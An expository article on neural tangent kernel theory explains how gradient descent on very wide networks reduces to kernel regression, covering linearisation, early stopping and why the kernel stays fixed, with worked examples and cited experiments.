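# The neural tangent kernel: what it proves about training and generalisation, and how far the results reach beyond very wide networks

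## What puzzle was the kernel meant to solve, and what is a kernel?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs to a neural network. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Training then reduces to kernel regression, a method statisticians had understood for decades. This reduction was attractive because, in the mid-2010s, there was no explanation for why networks train successfully when their training problem looks intractable, or why they predict well when they are large enough to memorise their data.

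### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and it depends on a much longer list θ of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. A network with one hidden layer of m units has the form

f(x; θ) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The network's output is the sum of the units' values, weighted by aⱼ. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of units, m, is the network's width. Deeper networks feed one layer of units into the next, and the number of layers, L, is the depth.

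Training starts from n examples, inputs xᵢ with known labels yᵢ, and searches for parameters that make a loss small. Most NTK theory uses the squared loss, C(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². The search begins at random weights, usually Gaussian ones, and proceeds by gradient descent: compute the gradient ∇C, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and take a small step the other way,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇C(θₜ),

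where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual practical version, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Theorists often let the steps become infinitely small, which turns the update into a differential equation, dθ/dt = −∇C(θ), called gradient flow.

### Why does training work at all?

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum of a convex loss, because every local minimum is also a global one. The squared loss is convex in the network's outputs but not in its weights. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) gives the example of the model y = w₁w₂x, trained to output 1 when x = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give zero loss, but the point halfway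 between them, (0, 0), gives a positive loss, so the loss is not convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so descent started there would never move. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) traces the non-convexity of real networks to the same multiplication of weights across layers and to the nonlinearities.

*Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) notes that training even very small networks is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known efficient algorithm handles every instance. In practice, however, simple local search finds a global minimum for over-parameterised networks, those with more parameters than training examples.

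Goodfellow and colleagues looked for the obstacles by training a range of networks, drawing a straight line in parameter space from the starting weights to the final ones, and computing the loss along it. The curve was mostly smooth and close to convex, and they concluded that SGD succeeds because these tasks are relatively easy to optimise. The observation has not held up well at larger scale. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found the convex shape only on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. With networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the loss stayed on a plateau and the error at chance level until close to the end of the line. In any case, plotting the loss after a successful run gives no reason to expect the next run to succeed. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* acknowledged in 2017 that no rigorous theory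 gave such a reason either.

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, point to proofs that gradient methods reach a global minimum in certain over-parameterised settings, but add that networks often still work when the conditions of those proofs don't hold.

### Why do the trained networks predict well?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks without changing any other setting. The networks fitted the new labels even though these had no relation to the images. The table gives their results without regularisation, which means without the usual techniques for steering training towards simpler solutions.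 Every network in the table reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
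| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The result also held on ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, where an Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to match any labels on n distinct d-dimensional inputs. In their construction, d weights project the inputs onto a single direction, chosen so that they become n different numbers, and another n weights place one unit's threshold just below each number. The first unit is then active on all n examples, the second on all but the lowest, and so on. This gives a triangular system of equations for the n output weights, which always has a solution.

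Classical learning theory explains good prediction by limits on capacity. A typical bound keeps the gap between training and test error below roughly √(c/n), where n is the number of training examples and c measures how rich the class of available functions is. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of richness, measures how well functions in the class can match random labels on the training inputs. These networks can match random labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is about as large as it can be and the bound allows any test error. The architecture and training algorithm alone can't explain good prediction either, because both stayed the same when the Inception network's test accuracy fell from 86% with true labels to 10% with random ones.

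Regularisation does not save the classical account, because it is not the main cause of good generalisation. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the reasons why training is easy must differ from the reasons why networks predict well, since optimisation remains easy even when nothing generalises. This matters for everything built on the NTK, because a theory could explain one without explaining the other. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still put the generalisation puzzle in much the same terms, describing a learning algorithm that generalises well despite having no simple model class.

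### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel k(x, x′) takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, on a scale set by γ. To qualify as a kernel, a similarity score must be symmetric, and the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) must never be negative for any points xᵢ and coefficients cᵢ (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*).

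That condition guarantees that a kernel is also an inner product of features, k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), where φ(x) is a possibly infinite list of quantities computed from x. For example, if x is a single number, the features (1, √2·x, x²) give the kernel (1 + xx′)².

Kernel regression fits a weighted sum of these features, f(x) = w · φ(x). Zhang and colleagues show how its formula falls out of SGD. Start at w = 0. Each step adds to w some multiple of φ(xᵢ), for whichever example the step uses, so w always has the form Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and the prediction becomes f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The features have dropped out and only kernel values remain. Requiring f to match the labels gives n linear equations, Kα = y, in which K is the Gram matrix, the n × n table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. If K is invertible, the solution is

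f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y,

where k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between the new input and the n training inputs. When the labels are noisy an exact fit may be undesirable, and the ridge version softens it:

f(x) = k(x, X) (K + nρI)⁻¹ y.

This function minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty ρ‖f‖². As ρ shrinks to zero it returns to the exact fit.

The quantity ‖f‖ is the function-space norm: the length of the shortest weight vector w that produces f. (The space in question, all functions that the kernel can build, goes by the name of reproducing kernel Hilbert space.) For the functions above, ‖f‖² = αᵀKα. With more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data, and kernel regression selects the shortest. Any other exact fit adds to w a component at right angles to every φ(xᵢ), which changes nothing at the training inputs and only makes w longer. For kernels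 such as the Gaussian, a small norm means a smooth function. The norm also controls the error. If the labels come without noise from a function f* that the kernel can build, Kanagawa and colleagues give the bound

|f*(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f*‖ √(k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)).

The square root depends only on where the training inputs lie, and it shrinks as they crowd around x.

### What the eigenvalues mean

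An eigenvector vⱼ of the Gram matrix K is a pattern of values across the training examples that K multiplies by a single factor λⱼ, its eigenvalue. Take two examples with similarity 0.9, each having similarity 1 with itself. The eigenvectors are "both labels equal", with eigenvalue 1.9, and "labels opposite", with eigenvalue 0.1. For an exact fit, ‖f‖² = Σⱼ (vⱼ · y)²/λⱼ, which is about 1.05 for the labels (1, 1) and 20 for the labels (1, −1). Patterns in which similar inputs get similar labels have large eigenvalues, so the kernel can fit them with a small norm.

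The eigenvalues λⱼ of K also determine the speed of training. Under gradient flow on w, the vector of errors on the training examples, r, obeys dr/dt = −Kr, so its component along the eigenvector vⱼ decays as e^(−λⱼt). In the example, the model learns the shared part of the labels 19 times faster than the difference between them. Jacot and colleagues took this as a reason to stop training early, before the model fits the slow directions, which may be mostly noise.

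All of this depends on the features φ staying fixed. The model is then linear in w, the squared loss is convex, and if every eigenvalue of K is positive, the training error goes to zero at a rate we can calculate from K. A trained network has no such guarantee, because training changes its hidden layers and therefore its features. With fixed features, however, someone must choose a good similarity measure in advance. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got 46% test error from a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, about the same as their fully connected networks, and 17% after passing the images through a convolutional network with random filters. Kernel methods also become slow on large datasets, since inverting K takes on the order of n³ operations.

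Kernel methods raise the same generalisation puzzle. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) trained kernel machines to zero or near-zero training error on six real and two synthetic datasets, and found that they predicted well on new data even when many of the labels were wrong. The Laplacian kernel, a less smooth relative of the Gaussian, needed only about twice as many passes over the data to fit random labels as to fit real ones. So depth is probably not what makes overfitting harmless. But Belkin and colleagues also proved that with noisy labels and smooth kernels, the norm of an exact fit must grow almost exponentially with the amount of data, which makes generalisation bounds that depend on the norm useless. Comparing norms between kernels is no better a guide to generalisation. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiments,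 a change of preprocessing raised the norm from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error. Turning a network into a kernel method would therefore fully answer the optimisation question, but replace the generalisation question with an easier one that was still unsolved in 2018.

### Wide networks before training

One link between networks and kernels dates from the 1990s. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Radford Neal with showing that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. With m hidden units and random weights, the network's output is a sum of m independent terms with the same distribution. If the variance of the output weights shrinks as 1/m, this sum tends to a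 Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by widening the layers one after another. Each layer's kernel follows from the one below. In the form that Jacot and colleagues use,

k₁(x, x′) = x · x′/d + β², and kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E(σ(u) σ(u′)) + β²,

where u and u′ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from kₗ, E denotes the average over them, and β sets the size of the biases. No randomness is left in the result: it depends only on the architecture and the variances of the initial weights.

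Conditioning this process on the training data gives the same average prediction as the ridge formula when nρ is the variance of the label noise. Lee and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with trained fully connected ReLU networks. The Gaussian process reached 55.66% test accuracy with 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, against 53.13% for the best network, and 98.75% with 50,000 MNIST digits, against 98.64%. Wider networks came closer to the Gaussian process.

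Yet the theorem concerns the network at initialisation. Conditioning on data is a Bayesian calculation that doesn't change the weights, and Lee and colleagues left open whether stochastic gradient descent approximates it. Describing gradient descent requires a different kernel, built from how the network's output changes with its weights.

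## What is the neural tangent kernel, and how does it describe training?

Gradient descent changes a network's outputs, or predictions, by adjusting its weights. We can derive the NTK using only the chain rule, by calculating how fast each output changes while the weights follow gradient flow.

### Deriving the kernel

Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output f(x; θ) with respect to the parameters. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the output at x changes as that weight increases. The loss C depends on the weights only through the outputs on the n training examples. Let gᵢ = ∂C/∂f(xᵢ) be the loss derivative at example i, which for the squared loss is simply the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. By the chain rule ∇C = Σᵢ gᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), so gradient flow is

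dθ/dt = −Σᵢ gᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

Now take any input x, in the training set or not. A second use of the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) gᵢ, where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and x′ with respect to the parameters. It is therefore a kernel, and its features are the entries of the gradient, one for each parameter. When the outputs at x and x′ depend on the parameters in similar ways, Θ(x, x′) is large, and correcting an error at x′ also changes the output at x. When the two gradients are orthogonal, training on x′ has no immediate effect on the output at x.

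For a linear model f(x) = w · φ(x), the gradient is φ(x) itself, so the NTK is the ordinary kernel φ(x) · φ(x′) and never changes. A network's gradient does depend on its current weights. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, works out the kernel for one hidden layer without biases, f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x):

Θ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ · x) σ(wⱼ · x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ · x) σ′(wⱼ · x′) (x · x′)].

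The first term comes from the output weights aⱼ and compares the hidden units' values at the two inputs. The second term comes from the hidden weights wⱼ. For ReLU units, the slope σ′ is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise, so the second term is the inner product x · x′, scaled by how many units are active on both inputs and how large their output weights are.

### What is exact and what is not

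The equation for df(x)/dt holds throughout gradient flow for a network of any width, depth or architecture, as long as the output is differentiable in the parameters. It doesn't require taking a limit or assuming anything about the initial weights. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved the squared-loss version for two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activations in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only after checking every step against the definitions.

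Θ is difficult to analyse because it depends on θ, which training changes. The kernel of an actual network at its current parameters, called the empirical NTK, is random at initialisation because the weights are random, and it then changes during training. Halverson remarks that an object with a three-line derivation must be fundamental, yet it "looks hopeless to work with". In the largest current models, the kernel is a sum over trillions of parameters.

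The two-weight model y = w₁w₂x, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to illustrate non-convexity, has a kernel that can be worked out by hand. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (w₂x, w₁x), so Θ(x, x′) = (w₁² + w₂²)xx′. Suppose we train the model to output 1 at x = 1, starting from the weights (0.5, 0.5). Gradient flow takes the weights to (1, 1), and the kernel at x = 1 rises from 0.5 to 2, so a given error changes the output four times as fast at the end of training as at the start. If the weights start at (0, 0), the kernel is zero and the output never changes, although its error is 1. The loss is convex as a function of the output, so the difficulty caused by non-convexity in the weights appears instead as a kernel that can be zero.

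The same point holds for any network. Jacot and colleagues show that under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate

dC/dt = −Σᵢⱼ gᵢ Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) gⱼ,

which is never positive. If every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is positive, the loss keeps falling for as long as any gᵢ is non-zero. But a guarantee that it falls to zero needs the eigenvalues to stay away from zero for the whole run, and the exact equation doesn't provide that.

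*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) integrates the exact equation over time. This expresses the trained network's output as its initial output plus a weighted sum over training examples of a "path kernel", the integral of Θ along the path that the weights took. Domingos concluded that deep networks essentially memorise their training data and match new inputs against it, and that this casts doubt on the common view that they discover new representations.

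The algebra is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one weight, whatever the new input. In Domingos's formula, the weights change with the new input, as Domingos acknowledges. The path kernel also depends on the labels, because they help determine the path. Computing it requires training the network first, so the formula can be used to attribute a trained network's prediction to training examples, but not to forecast that prediction. The formula also doesn't rule out learned representations, since a network that changes its hidden layers also changes its gradients, and the path kernel includes those changes.

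Practical training takes finite steps on random batches, so the equation is no longer exact. For a single step of size η, f(x) changes by −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) gᵢ plus an error of order η². *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes this error by averaging the gradient at x along the straight line between the old and new weights, while holding the training examples' gradients at their values before the step. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the integrated formula to SGD and common variants such as Adam. Their version describes the expected output, with an error of the order of the learning rate, and requires smoother activations than ReLU.

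### Solving the equation with a fixed kernel

Suppose now that Θ keeps its initial value throughout training, as Jacot and colleagues proved it does in the limit of infinite width. With the squared loss, the training errors r = f(X) − y then follow the same equation as in kernel regression, dr/dt = −Kr, with K now the Gram matrix of Θ. Its solution is

r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0).

As before, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−λt). For an arbitrary input x, the rate of change is −Θ(x, X) r(t), where Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. If K is invertible, integrating from 0 to t gives

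fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f₀(X)).

Everything on the right is available before training begins. As t grows the exponential dies away, leaving

f∞(x) = Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)].

The first term is the prediction of kernel regression with the NTK as the kernel. The bracketed term is the random initial function minus the kernel regression fit to that function's values at the training inputs. It is zero at the training inputs, so the network fits the labels exactly. At other inputs, it varies with the random initialisation.

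Averaging over many independently initialised wide networks removes the bracketed term, because their initial outputs average to zero. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) treats the initial output as a separate source of error and gives a remedy that needs less computation. It trains the difference between two identical copies of the network, divided by √2. The copies' outputs cancel at the start, so the initial output is zero everywhere. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel is unchanged. Zhu uses a similar method within a single network, duplicating every hidden unit and giving the two copies output weights of +1 and −1.

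### An example with two training points

Suppose a network has zero initial output and is trained with the squared loss C = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Its Gram matrix is fixed at K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the labels are (1, 0).

The eigenvectors of K are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The labels split equally between them: (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). Each part approaches its target at its own speed, so the outputs at time t are

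f(x₁) = ½(1 − e^(−3t)) + ½(1 − e^(−t)) and f(x₂) = ½(1 − e^(−3t)) − ½(1 − e^(−t)).

If a test point has a kernel value of 1.5 with each training point, its output at time t is ½(1 − e^(−3t)). Since K⁻¹y = (2/3, −1/3), the final output is 1.5 × 2/3 − 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5.

| Time t | Output at x₁ (label 1) | Output at x₂ (label 0) | Output at test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
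| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The output at x₂ starts at its correct value, zero, but training initially raises it. The only error at t = 0 is at x₁, and because Θ(x₂, x₁) = 1, reducing that error also raises the output at x₂, at first half as fast as the output at x₁. The output at x₂ peaks at about 0.19 and then returns to zero as the network slowly learns the difference between the two points. The test point is equally similar to both, so this difference doesn't affect its output, which has covered 95% of the distance to its final value by t = 1, compared with 79% for the output at x₁.

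The final output at the test point also depends on the initial output there. If the network had started at 0 on both training points but at 0.4 on the test point, training would have added the same 0.5 and the test output would have ended at 0.9. The training errors don't depend on the 0.4, so training doesn't remove it.

With finite steps of size η, the factor e^(−λt) becomes (1 − ηλ)ˢ after s steps. Training converges only if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue here is 3, so η must be below 2/3. At η = 1, the error along (1, 1) would change sign and double in size at every step.

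### Why stop early?

After training for time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the component of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. This fraction is close to 1 when λ is well above 1/t and close to 0 when it is well below. Ridge regression has a similar effect, keeping a fraction λ/(λ + nρ) of each component, with the cutoff near nρ instead of 1/t. Stopping early therefore regularises the network even though the loss has no penalty term. This helps when the components with small eigenvalues are mostly noise, which Jacot and colleagues considered typical, but it loses any true signal in those components. In the two-point example, a network stopped at t = 1 has learned only 63% of the difference between the labels, which helps only if that difference was a labelling mistake.

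The kernel's eigenvalues on real data can differ by a large factor. On 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, after dividing by the number of examples because their loss is an average. The first eigenvector is almost constant across the digits, so a wide network learns the average label about 42 times faster than the next-fastest pattern.

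Jacot and colleagues then tested the predicted decay. They gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from the initial function only along the second eigenvector. With a fixed kernel, the function should move to the target in a straight line, with its distance shrinking exponentially. Wider networks came closer to this behaviour. The narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts, and Jacot and colleagues suggest this was because the networks' kernels grew during training.

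A recent application is to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. These models first learn to produce new images and only much later start to reproduce their training data. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) traces the delay to the Gram matrix. Training on many noisy copies of each image splits the matrix's eigenvalues into two groups. The large ones correspond to the overall structure of the data, and the smallest ones to the noise particular to each image. In the paper's fixed-kernel calculation, the time needed to learn the overall structure doesn't grow with the number of images n, but the time before memorisation grows in proportion to n/d. More data therefore leaves a longer period in which to stop training before the model memorises. The split also appeared in networks of ordinary width whose kernels changed during training,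 and a penalty aimed at the small-eigenvalue group suppressed memorisation there. These results are better evidence than the calculation alone, which assumes a fixed kernel.

### The linearised network

The same solution has a counterpart among the weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

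f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This linearised network is linear in the weights but still a complicated, non-linear function of the input x. It is a linear model with the features φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀), so its NTK is constant and equal to the original network's kernel at initialisation. The closed-form solution above, approximate for a real network, is exact for this one. If J is the matrix whose rows are the training gradients ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), then K = JJᵀ and the weights follow

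θₜ − θ₀ = Jᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f₀(X)).

The two-point example needs only three weights. Let the gradients at the training points be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the gradient at the test point (0.5, 1, 0.5). Their inner products reproduce every kernel value used above: 2 and 2 for each training point with itself, 1 between the two, and 1.5 between the test point and each of them. Training ends with the weight change

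2/3 × (1, 1, 0) − 1/3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2/3, 1/3, −1/3).

This weight change has inner products of 1, 0 and 0.5 with the three gradients, which gives the same final outputs as before. Other changes also fit the labels, since adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) leaves both training outputs unchanged. Gradient flow never moves in that direction, because every step is a combination of the two training gradients. It therefore finds the shortest weight change that fits the data, just as kernel regression finds the function with the smallest norm.

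Lee and colleagues proved that, for the squared loss and a fixed training set, the gap between the outputs of a network of width m and its linearisation stays of order 1/√m throughout training. The proof assumes that the limiting kernel's Gram matrix has only positive eigenvalues and that the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues.

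They also showed that when only the output layer is trained, gradient descent reproduces the Bayesian prediction of the Gaussian process that describes a wide network before training. In this case, the tangent kernel is the Gaussian process's own kernel, and networks trained to convergence from different random starts are distributed like samples from the Bayesian posterior. When all layers are trained, the outputs are still Gaussian across random starts, but their mean and variance generally don't match those of any Bayesian posterior.

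### Testing the linearisation

Lee and colleagues tested both results on finite networks. They trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples and recorded their outputs along a line between two training inputs. The mean and spread of the outputs matched the formulas throughout training and differed visibly from the Bayesian prediction.

A second test followed a single ReLU network, with five hidden layers of width 2,048, as it learned to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. The closed-form solution tracked the network's loss, its outputs on individual images and its individual weights. The prediction was more accurate with the network's own kernel at initialisation than with the infinite-width kernel. This is because the measured change in the kernel during training shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, while the random difference between a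 finite network's initial kernel and the infinite-width limit shrinks only as 1/√m. At these widths, the main error in the infinite-width theory came from random initialisation.

The most demanding test used a wide residual network, a type of convolutional network, with 1,024 channels per layer. Lee and colleagues trained the network and its linearisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using SGD with momentum and the squared loss. The two had similar loss and accuracy curves.

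The gap between the network and its linearisation grew with the size of the training set, so a larger dataset needed a wider network to keep the gap equally small. The gap could also become large late in training under the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, though this happened later in wider networks. Cross-entropy keeps pushing some outputs towards infinity instead of towards a fixed target, so an early gap can keep growing.

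From these results, Lee and colleagues suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may be operating in the linearised regime. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they used very wide layers and learning rates small enough for gradient descent to stay close to gradient flow, both of which favour the linear approximation. Lee and colleagues also said that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linearised regime.

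## Why does the kernel stay fixed in a very wide network?

Jacot and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network's kernel stays fixed during training, even though the kernel depends on the weights and training changes them. For a network with one hidden layer, counting powers of the width m shows why.

### Counting in a two-layer network

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study the network

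f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), with j running from 1 to m.

The units are ReLUs, the inputs have length 1, the hidden weights wⱼ start as standard Gaussians, and each output weight aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only the hidden weights are trained. The network sums m terms with random signs, so the sum has a typical size of √m, and dividing it by √m gives an output of order 1.

The kernel of this network is

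Θ(x, x′) = x · x′ × (the fraction of hidden units active on both inputs).

At initialisation the units are independent, so this fraction behaves like the share of heads in m coin tosses. It is close to a fixed probability, with a random error of order 1/√m.

During training, each hidden unit follows

dwⱼ/dt = −(1/√m) aⱼ Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢ,

where gᵢ is the error on example i and the sum runs over the examples on which unit j is active. Each unit therefore moves by only order 1/√m. The output still changes by order 1, because the movements are coordinated. Unit j's movement carries the sign aⱼ, the output multiplies it by aⱼ again, and aⱼ² = 1, so the random signs disappear and the contributions add up. Each unit contributes 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and there are m of them.

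The kernel changes only when units switch on or off at some input. When each wⱼ moves by order 1/√m, only units with wⱼ · x already within that distance of zero can switch, and they make up a fraction of order 1/√m of the total. So the kernel changes by order 1/√m while the output changes by order 1.

Suppose we train on a single example with label 1, starting from an output of 0. About half the units are active, so the kernel is about 0.5 and the error decays as e^(−t/2). The error integrated over all time is 2, so wⱼ · x moves by 2/√m for each active unit, up if aⱼ = +1 and down if aⱼ = −1. This changes the output by (m/2) × (2/m) = 1, which brings it to the label. Some units that move down cross zero and switch off, which lowers the kernel slightly.

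| Width m | Movement of wⱼ · x (initial spread 1) | Typical random error in the initial kernel | Fall in the kernel during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

Du and colleagues proved that, for any training set in which no two inputs are parallel, the initial error and the change at any later time are both of order 1/√m if the network is wide enough.

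With smooth activations, the kernel can change even less. Each unit's slope σ′(wⱼ · x) shifts by order 1/√m, but because the direction of the shift depends on the random sign aⱼ, the shifts mostly cancel in the average and leave a change of order 1/m. In slides from 2019, Jacot and colleagues give the same rate for deep networks, and it agrees with the decay that Lee and colleagues measured.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, also explains why the kernel stays fixed, because it determines how much the gradient changes as the weights move. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, a smooth activation and fixed output weights, the Hessian has a separate block for each hidden unit, and every block carries the factor 1/√m. Each unit's weights move by order 1/√m, so the weights as a whole move a distance of order 1. The gradient therefore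 changes by at most order 1/√m, which is small compared with its length of order 1 when the network is wide. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) extends this scaling of the Hessian to deep networks with a linear output layer. It also points out that not every very wide network is linear in its weights.

### The ReLU kernel in closed form

For ReLU units we can work out the limiting fraction exactly. Take two unit inputs at an angle θ, and consider the plane that contains them. A unit is active on x if its weight vector, projected onto this plane, falls in the half-circle centred on x. The half-circles for x and x′ overlap in an arc of π − θ out of a full circle of 2π, and every direction is equally likely. This gives the formula in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019):

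Θ(x, x′) = x · x′ (π − θ)/(2π).

If we also train the output weights, the kernel gains the term (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π). This term is the average product of a unit's values at the two inputs.

| Angle between inputs | Hidden weights trained | Both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1/2 | 1 |
| 60° | 1/6 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.16 |
| 120° | −0.08 | −0.03 |

When only the hidden weights are trained, correcting an error at one input has no immediate effect on the network's output for any input at right angles to the first, because the gradient for each wⱼ is a multiple of the input. Training the output weights as well gives the correction some effect there, since many hidden units are active on both inputs.

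### The theorems for deep networks

Jacot and colleagues study fully connected networks of any depth L. They use the NTK parameterisation, which draws every weight and bias from a standard Gaussian, divides each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the previous layer's width, and multiplies the biases by a constant β. The more common convention leaves out the division and instead draws the initial weights with variance 1/width. Both conventions can represent the same functions, but the NTK parameterisation makes the derivative with respect to each weight smaller by a factor of 1/√width, so learning rates can be larger. Jacot and colleagues used a rate of 1.0 with β = 0.1, and compared the resulting behaviour to that of an ordinary network of width 100 trained at a rate of 0.01.

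Their theorem about initialisation builds on the layer kernels k₁, k₂ and so on, which describe a wide network before training. It also needs a version with derivatives, in which u and u′ are again Gaussian variables with covariance kₗ:

k̇ₗ₊₁(x, x′) = E(σ′(u) σ′(u′)).

Suppose the slope of σ is bounded. Then, as the hidden widths go to infinity, the NTK of the randomly initialised network converges in probability to a deterministic kernel Θ_L, which follows from

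Θ₁ = k₁ and Θₗ₊₁ = Θₗ k̇ₗ₊₁ + kₗ₊₁.

The term kₗ₊₁ comes from the weights and biases of the top layer, whose gradients are the values of the units below. The term Θₗ k̇ₗ₊₁ comes from all the lower layers, which affect the output through the slopes of the units in between. The proof adds one layer at a time and uses the law of large numbers to replace the average over each new hidden layer with an expectation. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation and the variances at initialisation. If the network has several outputs, they all have this kernel, and an error in one output doesn't affect the others.

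The theorem about training also requires the activation to have a bounded second derivative. If the total training signal up to a fixed time T (the size of the loss derivative added up over time) stays bounded as the widths grow, then the kernel stays at its initial limit from time 0 to T. The squared loss always meets this condition because the error never grows. The signal can also come from a second network instead of a fixed loss, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce data that another can't tell from real examples.

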